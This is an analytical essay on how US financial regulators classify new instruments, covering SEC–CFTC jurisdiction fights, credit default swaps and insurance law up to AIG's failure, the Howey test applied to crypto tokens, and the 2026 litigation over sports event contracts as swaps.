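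A similar product did appear, but as a security. Ruggins (2017), in *Building blocks*, a history of exchange-traded funds, regards the Philadelphia contract as the first such fund and reports that its failure inspired one in Toronto in 1990. The Toronto fund held the shares in its index, which avoided the objection that nothing backed the Philadelphia contract. The American Stock Exchange listed the first lasting American fund of this kind in 1993. State Street Global Advisors' *How SPY reinvented investing* puts trading in that fund at about $55 billion a day. American investors therefore got a close substitute after about four years, though it is hard to say how much of that delay was due to the ruling.

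If the contract had stayed a security, the stock exchanges would have gained new business and the SEC would have kept a wider jurisdiction. The other classification benefited the futures exchanges by removing three competitors to their own index futures. The Seventh Circuit noted that the futures exchanges were complaining about the SEC's failure to stop their rivals, not about regulation of their own activities.

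*Integrity and Competition in Chicago's Futures Markets* (Grundfest, 1989) argued that the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction gave the futures exchanges a monopoly. Grundfest proposed letting new instruments trade on both kinds of exchange, with each exchange under its own regulator, as options on foreign currencies already did. He was a commissioner at the SEC, which had lost the case, but the court made the same point about the exchanges' motives.

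The SEC also favoured the exchanges it regulated. In *Board of Trade of the City of Chicago v. SEC*, Judge Frank Easterbrook (1999) reports that the SEC approved options on three Dow Jones share indexes for the stock exchanges but blocked futures on two of them, objecting that those two indexes contained too few companies. The court found that the statute did not support this objection. Easterbrook, who had also written the 1989 opinion, noted that the law allowed options on a single company's shares but not futures on them. He thought this distinction looked like a political compromise, since nobody had suggested an economic reason for it. He added that if courts deferred to whichever agency had made the decision under review, the more restrictive agency would always prevail.

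### Why both agencies saw the contracts early

In both disputes the objecting agency knew about the contract almost from the start. Ginnie Mae futures began trading on 20 October 1975. By 13 November the SEC (1975) had sent the CFTC fourteen questions, including how speculators might manipulate the market and whether investors would overextend themselves. The CFTC sent the SEC four letters about index participations during 1988, before anyone had traded one. The disputes delayed the mortgage options and eliminated index participations in their original form, but they did not let damage build up unnoticed.

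Rivalry between the SEC and the CFTC was only part of the reason new products were challenged. An exchange needed approval before it could offer a new product, and the SEC published the applications, so the CFTC's staff did not have to search for them. The Chicago exchanges also had business to lose and could afford lawyers. They filed their first petition against index participations as soon as the SEC voted to approve them, before it had issued a written order. By contrast, two banks can agree on a contract privately without applying to an exchange, and their competitors may never hear of it.

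Early notice does not ensure that either agency protects buyers well. Longstreth warned that agencies whose markets compete may relax their rules to attract business, which a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, speaking of bank regulators, had called "competition in laxity". Longstreth expected the SEC and the CFTC to resist the temptation. In both disputes, the agencies wanted to regulate the instruments. If neither had wanted to, there would probably have been no letters between them and no lawsuit.

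## How did credit default swaps escape regulation as insurance?

Unlike index participations, credit default swaps could be traded without a regulator's approval. They began in the early 1990s as private agreements, mostly between large banks, which did not have to report them to anybody. They are derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, in this case whether a borrower pays its debts.

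### How the contract works

Suppose a bank owns $10 million of a company's bonds and fears that the company will default. It agrees to pay a seller of protection 1 per cent, or $100,000, a year for five years. If the company keeps paying its debts, the seller collects $500,000 in all and pays nothing. If the company defaults and its bonds fall to 40 cents on the dollar, the bank can either collect its $6 million loss from the seller in cash or hand over the bonds and receive the full $10 million.

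The contract changes in value long before any default. Suppose that after a year the company seems more likely to default, and a new buyer would have to pay 3 per cent for the same protection. The bank is saving $200,000 a year for the four years left, so its contract is worth up to $800,000. As this value rises, swaps often require the seller to hand over collateral, a deposit against what it may owe. The seller may need a lot of cash quickly even if the company has not missed a payment.

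A hedge fund that owns none of the bonds can sign the same contract as a bet that the company will fail. Traders call the bank's swap "covered" and the hedge fund's "naked". Because any number of people can bet on the same bonds, the sums that sellers promise can exceed the debt. Eric Dinallo, who ran the New York Insurance Department from January 2007 to July 2009, reported in his *Testimony to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2010) that estimates of the swap market in 2008 ran as high as $62 trillion. American companies' bonds and securities backed by mortgages and other loans came to about $16 trillion at the time.

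A covered swap closely resembles an insurance policy. In *Merrill Lynch International v. XL Capital Assurance*, a federal court in New York called a swap "an arrangement similar to an insurance contract" and compared the buyer's fee to a premium, as the law firm Anderson Kill (2009) noted. If the law had treated swaps as insurance, sellers would have needed an insurer's licence and reserves to pay claims. Banks could not have sold swaps, because they are not allowed to sell insurance.

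### The opinion that made the market possible

In 1997 the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body that mainly represents large investment banks, obtained an opinion from an English barrister, Robin Potts, who concluded that credit derivatives were not insurance. In the key passage, quoted by Juurikkala (2011) in *Credit Default Swaps and Insurance*, Potts wrote that the seller's duty to pay under a swap does not depend on the buyer's "sustaining a loss or having a risk of loss". The buyer therefore needed no insurable interest, meaning a stake in the thing insured, such as a homeowner has in a house.

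Both elements depend on the wording of the contract, which the banks' lawyers wrote. If a swap required the bank to prove its loss before collecting, it would have been hard to classify as anything but insurance. A swap that pays the buyer the fall in the bonds' price, whether or not the buyer has lost anything, gives the same bank nearly the same money, but on Potts's reasoning it isn't insurance. Potts accepted that the economic effect could be similar but thought this was unlikely to settle the matter. He advised ISDA to add a clause stating that the parties did not intend to make an insurance contract. ISDA's standard documents also avoid insurance vocabulary, and call collateral "credit support".

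Juurikkala quotes an anonymous ISDA representative who said that without the opinion "there would have been no market at all". Yet it was a private opinion sponsored by an interested party, and it bound no court. Because there was hardly any case law on swaps, the opinion served as a precedent even though it had never been tested at trial.

Juurikkala makes four arguments against it. The first is that many swaps do protect the buyer against a loss. When a bank buys protection on loans that it made and cannot transfer, the borrower's default must cost the bank money, even if the contract doesn't say so.

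He also disputes that insurance requires a loss. Life insurance pays a fixed sum on a death without anyone calculating what the death cost, and some property policies pay an agreed amount if the property is destroyed. The Law Commission, which reviews English law and recommends reforms, thought credit derivatives most resembled policies of this type.

The third argument concerns insurable interest, which English law requires for an insurance contract to be valid but does not include in the definition of insurance. Someone who insures a stranger's house has bought insurance, but the policy is void. On this view, a naked swap would be a void insurance contract rather than a valid contract of some other kind.

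Finally, English courts look at the substance of a contract more than its labels. In one case, judges found that a motorists' association was in the insurance business because it promised chauffeurs to members who lost their licences for drink-driving. Banks' own dealings showed how similar credit default swaps were to insurance. A "transformer" company would sell a swap and then buy ordinary credit insurance from a licensed insurer, sometimes on identical terms. The same risk was then a derivative on one side of the company and insurance on the other.

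The argument about life insurance weakens the Potts opinion most, because it removes the element on which Potts relied. The argument about insurable interest is sound in law, but if a court had accepted it, many existing swaps might have been void, and some sellers might have committed a crime by selling insurance without authorisation. Once the market was large, a judge or regulator would have needed courage to reach that conclusion. Juurikkala calls the Potts opinion inconclusive but does not claim that insurance law would be the best way to regulate swaps.

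### New York's answer to a narrow question

In the United States, the states make most insurance law, and New York was London's chief rival as a centre for swaps. In 2000 market participants asked New York's Insurance Department whether a swap was insurance if payment was "not dependent upon the buyer having suffered a loss". The department said no. In wording the question this way, the participants had already assumed the point that decided the matter for Potts, that the buyer could be paid without suffering a loss.

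Dinallo calls this "a very carefully crafted question". In his view, it concerned only naked swaps, and the firms behind it were careful not to ask about covered ones. The market then treated the reply as a ruling on all swaps. When the state changed its position, the New York Governor's office gave a different account, stating in *Governor Paterson Announces Plan to Limit Harm to Markets From Damaging Speculation* (2008) that the department had ruled in 2000 that no credit default swaps were insurance.

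The wording of the question favours the broader reading more than Dinallo allows. It describes the contract's terms but not the buyer, so it also covers a standard swap bought by a bank that owns the bonds, since that bank can collect without proving a loss. Dinallo's distinction works only if the test is whether the buyer actually suffers a loss, not whether the contract requires one. Potts and the department had looked at the contract's terms, whereas Dinallo and Juurikkala look at what happens to the buyer.

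Dinallo had a reason to blame the question rather than the department he later led. He was more candid in an earlier interview. Dunbar (2008), in *Default swaps are insurance policies insists Dinallo*, reports him saying that New York law already defined a swap as insurance when the buyer had an existing exposure and had incurred a loss. The department had never enforced this, out of deference to the derivatives industry. In 2004 the state legislature wrote swaps into its law on bond insurance, approving by statute what the department had already been allowing.

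### How Congress closed off the other categories

The law on futures might also have applied to credit default swaps, because swaps in general resembled futures. Futures had to trade on a regulated exchange with a clearing house behind them. In 1989 the CFTC excused swaps from this rule if the parties negotiated each one individually. Then in 1992 ISDA published a standard agreement with eighteen pages of fixed clauses, and swaps began to look alike.

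On 7 May 1998 the CFTC published a concept release, a document an agency uses to seek public comment before it drafts any rule. The CFTC asked whether swap dealers should have to report their trades, hold capital or use a clearing house, and promised that any resulting rules would apply only to new contracts. According to *The Role of Derivatives in the Financial Crisis* (2010) by Michael Greenberger, a law professor who worked at the CFTC at the time, the agency found in the release that standardised swaps were almost certainly trading in breach of the futures law.

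The CFTC was concerned because derivatives had already caused losses. Orange County in California had lost about $1.6 billion on them in 1994 and gone bankrupt. Two companies had sued Bankers Trust over swaps they did not understand, drawing on more than 6,500 recordings in which the bank's staff discussed their clients' ignorance.

The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC all opposed the release. On the day it appeared, they asked Congress to intervene, and Congress eventually barred the CFTC from acting on it for six months. The SEC helped to stop the CFTC from asking questions about a new contract, although ten years earlier it had fought the CFTC for the right to regulate one.

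In September 1998 a hedge fund called Long-Term Capital Management lost $4.6 billion within weeks, partly on derivatives. Fourteen financial institutions put in $3.6 billion to keep it from collapsing, because they feared its failure would bring down others. A working group of the same federal agencies then recommended giving the regulators more power to demand information about derivatives. But in November 1999 it advised Congress to exclude most financial swaps from the futures law. Lawrence Summers, then Treasury secretary, warned of "a cloud of legal uncertainty" that could drive the business abroad.

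Congress took this advice in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which President Clinton signed on 21 December 2000. The Act removed swaps between large, sophisticated parties from the CFTC's rules and left the SEC with power only over fraud. It also overrode state gambling laws, including a 1909 New York law that made it a felony to run a bucket shop, a business where customers bet on share prices without anyone buying or selling the shares. Dinallo thinks the New York law described a naked swap exactly.

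If he is right, the older law treated covered swaps as insurance and naked swaps as illegal bets. In the Act, Congress lifted the ban on naked swaps but left state insurance law in force, so the status of covered swaps did not change. Dinallo supposes that the drafters thought New York's letter had already dealt with covered swaps. These swaps therefore escaped insurance law in the largest American market only because one state office had answered "no" to a question that the industry had worded.

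### Hu's cubbyholes

The law professor Henry Hu criticised this way of handling new instruments before credit default swaps existed. His article *Swaps, the Modern Process of Financial Innovation* (1989) concerned the Basel Accord of 1988, an international agreement on how much capital banks must hold against losses. Officials set the capital required for a swap from a few facts, including its type, length and size and the kind of firm on the other side. Hu called this the "cubbyhole" approach, and in *Systemic Risk and Financial Innovation* (2013) he restates why he thought it "was bound to fail".

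Banks had an incentive to design contracts that only just qualified for a more favourable regulatory category. New products would also appear faster than officials could add categories, since a more detailed system was not politically or administratively feasible. And a bank could invent a derivative without anyone's approval, so "a regulator may not even be aware of the existence of a swap".

Credit default swaps later illustrated the first problem in the same rules Hu had examined. Juurikkala explains that the Basel rules counted a claim on an insurer at full risk, but a claim on a bank in a rich country at only a fifth of that. A bank could therefore hold less capital against a set of loans if it bought protection from another bank as a swap, but not if it bought the same protection from an insurer.

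Hu's account of officials who sort products mechanically or never hear of them fits New York less well. New York's officials heard about credit default swaps directly from the people who traded them, who put their question in a form that invited one answer. The officials lacked the knowledge to see what the question left out. Hu had also written about this problem in *Misunderstood Derivatives* (1993), which noted general agreement that "regulators know less than the bankers and that they know too little". He quoted a senior Bank of England official who thought the gap "too great for normal communication". One of his footnotes lists AIG Financial Products, a subsidiary of an insurance group, among the derivatives dealers.

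### AIG Financial Products

American International Group (AIG) owned 71 insurance companies in the United States in 2008. State regulators made each of them hold reserves that the parent company could not take for other purposes. AIG Financial Products was not an insurer, so no insurance regulator supervised it. Dinallo puts its credit default swaps at about $440 billion.

Buyers accepted Financial Products' promises because AIG guaranteed them and had the highest possible credit rating. But that rating reflected the strength of AIG's insurance companies, whose assets the buyers could not claim. AIG had bought a small savings bank in 1999, so the group's federal supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision, an agency for savings banks. The office, whose expertise was in home loans, acknowledged to the Senate that it was also responsible for Financial Products.

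European banks bought about $307 billion of AIG's swaps to reduce the capital they had to hold. These swaps brought in only $156 million in the first half of 2008, a rate of about 0.1 per cent a year. Much of the rest protected Wall Street firms against falls in the value of securities backed by risky mortgages. Those swaps had cost AIG almost $30 billion by the end of 2008.

AIG had promised buyers collateral if the securities lost value or if its own credit rating fell. By August 2008 it was warning that a downgrade could force it to find up to $18 billion at once. The rating agencies downgraded AIG on 15 September. AIG did not have the cash, and the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion in return for 79.9 per cent of the company.

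How much this mattered to the wider crisis is in dispute. Greenberger and a paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, both link derivatives to AIG's failure. Greenberger also blames credit default swaps for much of the crisis, but the Cato paper finds that derivatives otherwise played a minor role.

### Would the insurance category have prevented it?

New York required bond insurers to build up reserves ranging from 0.55 per cent of the sum guaranteed for municipal bonds to 2.5 per cent for the riskiest bonds (or half of each year's premiums, if that was more). On $440 billion of swaps, those percentages come to roughly $2.4 billion and $11 billion. Even the higher figure is well below both the $18 billion in collateral that AIG feared it would have to raise and its eventual losses.

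The reserves might instead have deterred AIG. At the lowest rate, it would have had to set aside about $1.7 billion for the swaps it sold to European banks, more than five years of the fees those swaps earned. It would presumably have charged far more or sold far fewer. A licensing rule would have had an even larger effect, by putting Financial Products under an agency that specialised in judging whether sellers could pay.

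However, companies that did have such a regulator also got into trouble. Bond insurers, known as monolines because they sell only one kind of insurance, held New York licences and reserves. They too sold protection on mortgage securities, often through swaps, and several came close to insolvency when those securities collapsed. Dinallo told Dunbar that his department had been complacent. It had allowed the swaps because Wall Street preferred them to ordinary policies, and it "never foresaw the possibility of rehabilitation on this scale" (rehabilitation is New York's term for an insurer's bankruptcy). His deputy admitted that the department had not looked deeply at the models the insurers used to measure risk.

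Writing the contracts as swaps made things worse. An ordinary bond insurance policy pays when the bond's issuer defaults, even if the insurer is in trouble. A swap could fall due at its full market value as soon as the insurer failed, which might have left nothing for the towns and hospitals that held ordinary policies. The missing element mattered because if sellers had owed money only after a buyer's actual loss, neither AIG nor the monolines would have faced sudden demands based on market prices.

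The licence did give officials a way to contain the damage. Because Dinallo could delay payments to the creditors of a failed insurer, the banks that had bought protection from two monolines agreed to write off some of what they were owed. AIG's insurance companies were also taking risks, by lending out securities and investing the cash they received in mortgage bonds. Because state regulators supervised these companies, they had been discussing the lending with AIG since July 2006, and the programme had shrunk from $76 billion to $58 billion before the crisis at Financial Products caused a run on it. This is Dinallo's account of his own department's work, and progress was slow, but nobody was doing even this much about the swaps.

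Some lawyers still reject the insurance label. Todd Henderson, in a post called *Credit Derivatives Are Not ‘Insurance’* (2009) for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, saw little or no sense in treating the contracts as insurance even when they reduce the buyer's risk. His law review article of the same name accepts that they need some other regulation. Shapo (2009), in *Financial Oversight Failure Highlights Effectiveness of Insurance Regulation*, objects that insurers pool many separate risks and rely on the law of large numbers. Few houses burn down in any one year, so the premiums from the rest cover the losses. A swap, by contrast, involves two parties trading a single risk. Shapo was writing for a trade association of insurers, which did not want the public to blame insurance regulation for AIG, but the monolines' troubles support his point about pooling. Mortgage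 securities across the country lost value together, and reserves sized for scattered losses cannot cover that.

Kimball-Stanley (2008), in *Insurance and Credit Default Swaps*, takes the opposite side, starting from why insurance has special rules. One reason is moral hazard, the danger that people who would profit from a loss may cause it or stop trying to prevent it. A lender protected by a swap has less reason to be careful about its borrowers. Schwarcz, in *Regulating Derivatives*, groups credit default swaps with guarantees and argues that the lack of an insurable-interest rule can make the swaps more dangerous to the economy.

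Brewer's test, which requires a justified rule connecting an analogy's shared features to its result, helps to sort out this disagreement. Insurers must keep reserves because customers pay now for a promise that the seller may have to honour years later. Buyers of swaps are in the same position whether or not they own the bonds, so the reason for requiring reserves doesn't depend on proof of loss. The requirement of an insurable interest exists to stop people from gambling on other people's misfortunes, so its absence from a swap is a reason for more concern. Neither justification supports leaving sellers unsupervised because buyers need not prove a loss. Shapo's objection shows only that the insurance category would have needed different reserve figures.

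### New York reverses itself, briefly

The Hedge Fund Law Report (2008) noted that Dinallo began publicly suggesting in May 2008 that covered swaps might be insurance. On 22 September, a week after AIG's downgrade, Governor David Paterson announced that New York would treat covered swaps as insurance from January 2009, so that only licensed insurers could sell them. The rules would not apply to existing contracts or naked swaps, although Paterson himself said speculators held most of the market.

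The plan depended on telling covered swaps from naked ones, which is hard. Dinallo gives the example of a supplier that buys protection on a customer's debt because it fears the customer won't pay its invoices. The supplier could lose money if the customer defaults, but it owns no bonds. Another buyer might own the bonds at first, then sell them and keep the swap.

The day after the announcement, the chairman of the SEC asked Congress to give his agency power over the market, according to Davis Polk's *New York and SEC Move to Regulate Credit Default Swaps* (2008), a law firm's note to clients. On 20 November Dinallo told a congressional committee that New York would delay its plan indefinitely, according to the firm's *New York Revises its Plan to Regulate Credit Default Swaps* (2008). He later explained that federal regulators had asked for the delay, and he credited the plan with pushing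 them to act. In 2010 Congress created separate rules for swaps and barred the states from regulating them as insurance.

### What officials knew, and what they could have done

Officials knew about these contracts for most of their history. In 1992 the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York told bankers to take "a very, very hard look" at their derivatives and similar business. The CFTC's release listed specific losses, and the hedge fund's near-collapse in 1998 showed that one firm's positions could threaten other firms. In 2002 Britain's financial regulator acknowledged in a paper that some buyers of credit default swaps had an insurable interest.

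They did not know who had promised what to whom. Dinallo says that because nobody had to report swaps, there was "no valid data" in 2008 on how many existed or how many were naked. AIG disclosed the size of its position in its accounts, though few people read them in time. This ignorance partly explains what they missed, but much of it resulted from earlier decisions. In its 1998 release, the CFTC had asked whether dealers should report their trades, and Congress stopped it from pursuing the question.

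The CFTC is the clearest case of an agency that knew of a danger but could not act, because Congress first suspended its inquiry and then removed swaps from its rules. The Office of Thrift Supervision had power over AIG but did not use it effectively. AIG was also misclassified, because its purchase of a savings bank had placed a derivatives dealer in a category designed for home lenders.

The best description is that New York had the power to regulate some swaps as insurance and did not use it. Dinallo's statement that the law already covered some swaps and that the department chose not to enforce it is strong evidence, since it reflects badly on the office he ran. The missing element gave officials a respectable reason for a choice that the industry, the Treasury and Congress all wanted. Better analogies would not have changed those preferences. Dinallo thinks somebody would have overruled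 New York if it had tried to regulate swaps alone in 2000, and the CFTC's experience makes that easy to believe. But an attempt would at least have forced the sellers to argue in public that a promise to pay when a bond defaults needs no reserves behind it.

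## Do broad, flexible categories catch more?

Credit default swaps fell outside the insurance category because the contracts did not require proof of loss. Lawmakers can try to prevent such gaps with a catch-all category, broad enough to cover things that nobody has invented yet. One example is the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair practices. Another is the term "investment contract", which the Securities Act of 1933 lists as a security alongside stocks and bonds but does not define.

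### The orange groves

The U.S. Supreme Court defined "investment contract" in *SEC v. Howey* (1946). The Howey Company planted about 500 acres of Florida citrus a year, kept half and sold the rest to the public to finance more planting. It offered each buyer one contract for the land and another for its care. Most buyers were business and professional people from other states who knew nothing about growing oranges. They held 1.33 acres on average, in unfenced plots that they could locate only with a register of boundaries. Under the care contract, which usually ran for ten years without a right to cancel, a sister company took possession of the land, grew and sold the fruit, and paid each owner a share of the profits.

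The companies had not registered with the SEC, because they said they were selling land. Two lower courts agreed with them, but the Supreme Court did not. It set out a four-part test, and the groves met every part.

1. People invest money. The buyers paid for land and trees.
2. The money goes into a common enterprise. The plots were too small to be worth farming alone, and the company pooled the fruit.
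3. The investors expect a profit. The company's salesmen suggested about 10 per cent a year over ten years.
4. The profit comes solely from other people's efforts. The sister company did the farming and the selling.

Later courts relaxed the word "solely", so the law still protects a buyer who does a little of the work.

Justice Frankfurter dissented, arguing that the Court should accept the finding of both lower courts that the land and care contracts were separate agreements. His view had some support, since buyers could refuse the care contract and some did. The majority answered that the statute covers offers as well as sales, and that the company was offering most people a share in a citrus business along with a deed to land. State courts had long read the same phrase in their own investment laws this way, judging a deal by its economic reality and giving little weight to its form.

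In *Howey*, the Supreme Court judged the sale of orange groves by its economic substance. If it had judged the sale by its paperwork, any promoter could have avoided securities law by handing out deeds. The barrister whose 1997 opinion kept credit default swaps out of insurance law looked instead at what the contract required, which the banks' lawyers controlled. The *Howey* test also makes it easier to find relevant similarities, because its elements follow from the reason for the rule. Investors who depend on a promoter need to know what the promoter knows, whether the money goes into oranges or railways.

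The test has since covered some odd products. ETS Payphones sold payphones to more than 10,000 people for about $300 million, leased them back and promised a fixed 14 per cent a year. The phones never earned enough to cover the payments, which depended on money from new buyers. The U.S. Department of Justice's brief cited an earlier ruling that Congress wanted the securities laws to cover investments of any form, "by whatever name they are called", and in 2004 the Supreme Court unanimously agreed that the payphone deals were investment contracts. But the SEC had sued only in September 2000, the month the company went bankrupt.

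### Digital tokens

A digital token is an entry on a blockchain, a shared ledger maintained by many computers. Its owner can usually sell it to anyone. In 2016 a venture called The DAO sold tokens to raise money for other projects. Token holders would vote on proposals and share any earnings. JD Supra (2017) reports that The DAO raised about $150 million in May, but a hacker then exploited a flaw in its code to take about $50 million before it had financed any projects.

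In July 2017 the SEC concluded that the tokens were securities (SEC, 2017). It said that whether a sale involves a security depends on the economic realities, "regardless of the terminology or technology used". Buyers had paid in ether, a digital currency, and the SEC counted this as an investment of money. They could vote, but only on proposals approved by people the founders had chosen, so their profits still depended on others.

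The SEC therefore easily applied a test from 1946 to software. But it published its report thirteen months after the theft and brought no charges. Investors recovered their money because the people who ran the ledger agreed to rewrite it.

Far larger losses followed. The dates below show how early officials acted at five token ventures.

| Venture | Earlier official action | Loss | SEC action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
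| The DAO | None specific to it | June 2016: theft of about $50 million | July 2017: report, no charges |
| Telegram | None specific to it | Partial: buyers got most of their money back | October 2019: lawsuit before the tokens' release |
| Terraform | September 2021: SEC subpoena about another of its products | May 2022: its tokens lose about $40 billion in value | February 2023: lawsuit |
| Celsius | September 2021: state regulators challenge its interest accounts | June 2022: withdrawals stop, with about $4.7 billion owed to customers | July 2023: lawsuit |
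| FTX | August 2022: federal deposit insurer orders its American arm to stop false claims about insurance | November 2022: bankruptcy, with about $8 billion of customers' money missing | December 2022: charges against its founder |

The SEC's best result was its case against Telegram, a messaging company that had raised $1.7 billion by selling rights to future tokens. The SEC sued before Telegram delivered any tokens, a court blocked the delivery, and the company agreed to return more than $1.2 billion. Successes like this are easy to undercount because nobody reports losses that were prevented.

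Celsius took customers' crypto tokens and paid interest on them. Regulators in New Jersey, Texas and Alabama objected under state securities laws nine months before Celsius stopped withdrawals. They objected because the accounts were unregistered, and they did not know how badly the company was doing. The objection was still right because registration would have forced Celsius to publish financial statements that might have revealed its condition. Celsius kept operating, and the SEC sued it a year after it went bankrupt.

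FTX fits the category less well. Its customers lost money because the exchange spent their deposits, which had little to do with whether the tokens it listed were securities. FTX also owned a small American derivatives exchange regulated by the CFTC, whose rules require exchanges to keep customers' money separate. That money was still there after the collapse.

In August 2021 the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler, publicly described crypto as rife with fraud and said that many tokens might be unregistered securities. But no one can tell from a general warning which firm is about to fail. The SEC learns this mainly from the accounts that firms file when they register, and a firm that denies selling securities doesn't register. A flexible test makes that denial easier to defend, because a lawyer can nearly always find one part of the test to dispute.

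### The same token, judged twice

The SEC sued Ripple Labs in December 2020 over a token called XRP, which Ripple had been selling since 2013. In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres of the federal court in Manhattan ruled partly for each side. She found that Ripple's direct sales to hedge funds and other institutions, worth about $729 million, were investment contracts because those buyers knew they were funding Ripple. She found that its sales on exchanges, worth about $757 million, were not, because the trades were anonymous and a buyer could not know whether the money went to Ripple or to another trader.

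The reasoning follows the wording of the test, since buyers who don't know who is selling may not be relying on the seller's efforts. But the result protects professional investors and leaves out the public, whom Congress mostly wrote the law to protect. Eighteen days later, Judge Jed Rakoff, in the same courthouse, rejected the distinction in the SEC's case against Terraform. No appeals court resolved the disagreement, because the SEC and Ripple dropped their appeals in 2025. Ripple remained liable for a $125 million penalty.

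By then the SEC had new leadership. In February 2025 it dropped its case against Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, although a judge had allowed most of that case to proceed the year before. In May it dropped its case against Binance, the largest in the world. Gensler had said that the vast majority of tokens were securities, and in July 2025 his successor, Paul Atkins, said that most were not. Congress had not changed the definition in between. The drawback of a test as flexible as *Howey* is that both chairmen could defend their positions under it.

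In July 2025 the House of Representatives passed the Clarity Act, a bill that would settle much of this in statute. According to Amendment's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*, it would divide tokens between the SEC and the CFTC, and a token could move from one to the other once its blockchain was certified as "mature". The Senate failed to advance the bill on 15 September 2026, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). How a new token is classified therefore still depends on the 1946 test and on who runs the SEC.

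### A definition that covered fire insurance

After the 2008 crisis, Congress wanted a definition of "swap" that banks could not avoid by wording their contracts differently. The definition in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act includes any contract for a payment that depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". This plainly covers credit default swaps, but it also covers a homeowner's fire policy, which pays if the house burns down.

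The consequences would have been absurd. The Act barred states from regulating swaps as insurance, so state regulators would have lost control of home insurance. It also barred ordinary people from entering into a swap except on a registered exchange, so a family could not have bought a fire policy from an insurer.

In 2012 the SEC and the CFTC excluded insurance from the definition of a swap. To qualify for the exclusion, a product must require the holder to have an insurable interest throughout, to prove a loss and to collect no more than that loss. The holder also cannot trade the policy separately from the thing insured, and a state or federal insurance regulator must supervise the seller. The exclusion therefore relies on loss and insurable interest, the same two elements whose absence had kept swaps out of insurance law. For bond insurance, the agencies added that only the insurer may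 choose to pay early, which addresses the sudden demands that had threatened the bond insurers in 2008.

They also listed household arrangements that they would not treat as swaps, such as fixed-price heating oil contracts, mortgages with a locked interest rate and extended warranties, but the list did not include sports bets.

### Is a bet on a football game a swap?

An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if something happens and nothing otherwise. If a "Yes" contract on an election trades at 60 cents, traders think the outcome is about 60 per cent likely. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that registered exchanges listed about five new kinds of event contract a year between 2006 and 2020, then 131 in 2021 and about 1,600 in 2025. Sports account for most of the trading on Kalshi, a leading exchange for these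 contracts.

Congress anticipated some of this in the 2010 Act, which lets the CFTC prohibit event contracts that involve illegal activity, terrorism, assassination, war or "gaming" if it finds them contrary to the public interest. During the debate, Senator Blanche Lincoln said the agency should stop contracts that "exist predominantly to enable gambling", a remark quoted in a Nevada federal court's October 2025 order. This history supports both sides. It suggests that Congress did not want sports betting on futures exchanges, but Congress would hardly have given the CFTC power to forbid gaming contracts if it thought they were outside the agency's jurisdiction.

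The CFTC used to take the restrictive view. A 2011 regulation prohibited contracts involving gaming, and in 2020 its staff proposed to block an exchange's contracts on professional football, which led the exchange to withdraw them. The agency later barred Kalshi's contracts on control of Congress, arguing that betting on an election is itself gaming. A federal court overruled it in 2024, holding that a contract involves gaming only if the event it depends on is a game.

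Kalshi won that case partly by arguing that Congress did not want sports betting on these markets. In 2025, after a change of leadership at the CFTC, exchanges began listing sports contracts in earnest. The agency began reviewing two of them but took no further action. It also dropped its appeal in the election case, and in February 2026 it withdrew a proposed rule that would have tightened the ban (CFTC 2026).

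State officials then tried to apply their gambling laws. Kalshi replied that its contracts were swaps, over which the CFTC has exclusive jurisdiction when they trade on a registered exchange. Three federal appeals courts have now answered:

- In April 2026 the Third Circuit held by two votes to one that the contracts are swaps and that New Jersey cannot apply its gambling laws to them, as Holland & Knight (2026) explain. The dissenting judge warned that this could "radically upend the legal landscape" of gambling, in a passage that Morvillo Abramowitz's *A Swap By Any Other Name* quotes.
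- In August a unanimous Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Nevada. The judges declined to give the definition its "broadest possible reading" because, as they put it, "Kalshi has a gambling problem". According to Sweat (2026), in *Kalshi Has a Gambling Problem*, they quoted the company's advertisement for "the first app for legal sports betting in all 50 states".
- In September the Sixth Circuit ruled unanimously for Ohio and Tennessee. It held that the contracts are not swaps and that state gambling law would apply even if they were, as Tupikova (2026) reports in *Sixth Circuit Rules 3-0 That Ohio and Tennessee Can Enforce Gambling Law*.

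The disagreement is largely about what it means for an event to be "associated with" an economic consequence. A cup final affects hotels, sponsors and broadcasters, so on a literal reading a contract on the result qualifies as a swap. In a November 2025 order that the Ninth Circuit upheld, Judge Andrew Gordon required the event itself to have a potential economic consequence, not counting effects on outsiders such as people who have bet on it. He also excluded consumer transactions that nobody had historically called swaps. The literal reading follows the words Congress chose, but it has no obvious limit, and the 2012 exclusions show that even the agencies responsible for the definition found it too broad.

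In October 2026 the CFTC issued two rules under which a bet with a bookmaker is not a swap, but a contract on the same game is a swap if people trade it on an exchange, according to VitalLaw's *CFTC* (2026). Exchange customers trade with each other at market prices, while a bookmaker sets the odds and takes the other side. That difference matters if the danger is market manipulation, but not if the danger is that people gamble away money they need.

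Thirty-nine states have urged the Supreme Court to hear New Jersey's appeal. So have Christopher Dodd, the former senator after whom the 2010 Act is partly named, and Gensler, who ran the CFTC when it first carried out the Act. They say Congress did not make the agency a betting regulator, as Tupikova (2026) reports in *Dodd, Gensler and the AGA Tell the Supreme Court*. Statements by lawmakers and officials sixteen years later are weaker evidence than the text, though Lincoln's remark at the time supports the same view.

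Late in October the CFTC sued Utah to stop the state enforcing its gambling law, and the next day Utah prosecutors charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies. *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (Vladeck, 2026) reports that three petitions were before the Supreme Court on 9 November. On 4 December the CFTC approved its final rule on which event contracts are against the public interest (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). In the version it proposed in June, the CFTC treated sports contracts as gaming but favoured allowing most of them.

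### What a broad category costs

Broad categories reduce gaps in agencies' authority. Under a narrower definition of "security", the SEC might have had no case against Telegram. Since 2010, nobody can sell a credit default swap outside federal law merely by removing the requirement to prove a loss. An agency with broad authority can use it the day a new product appears, without waiting for Congress.

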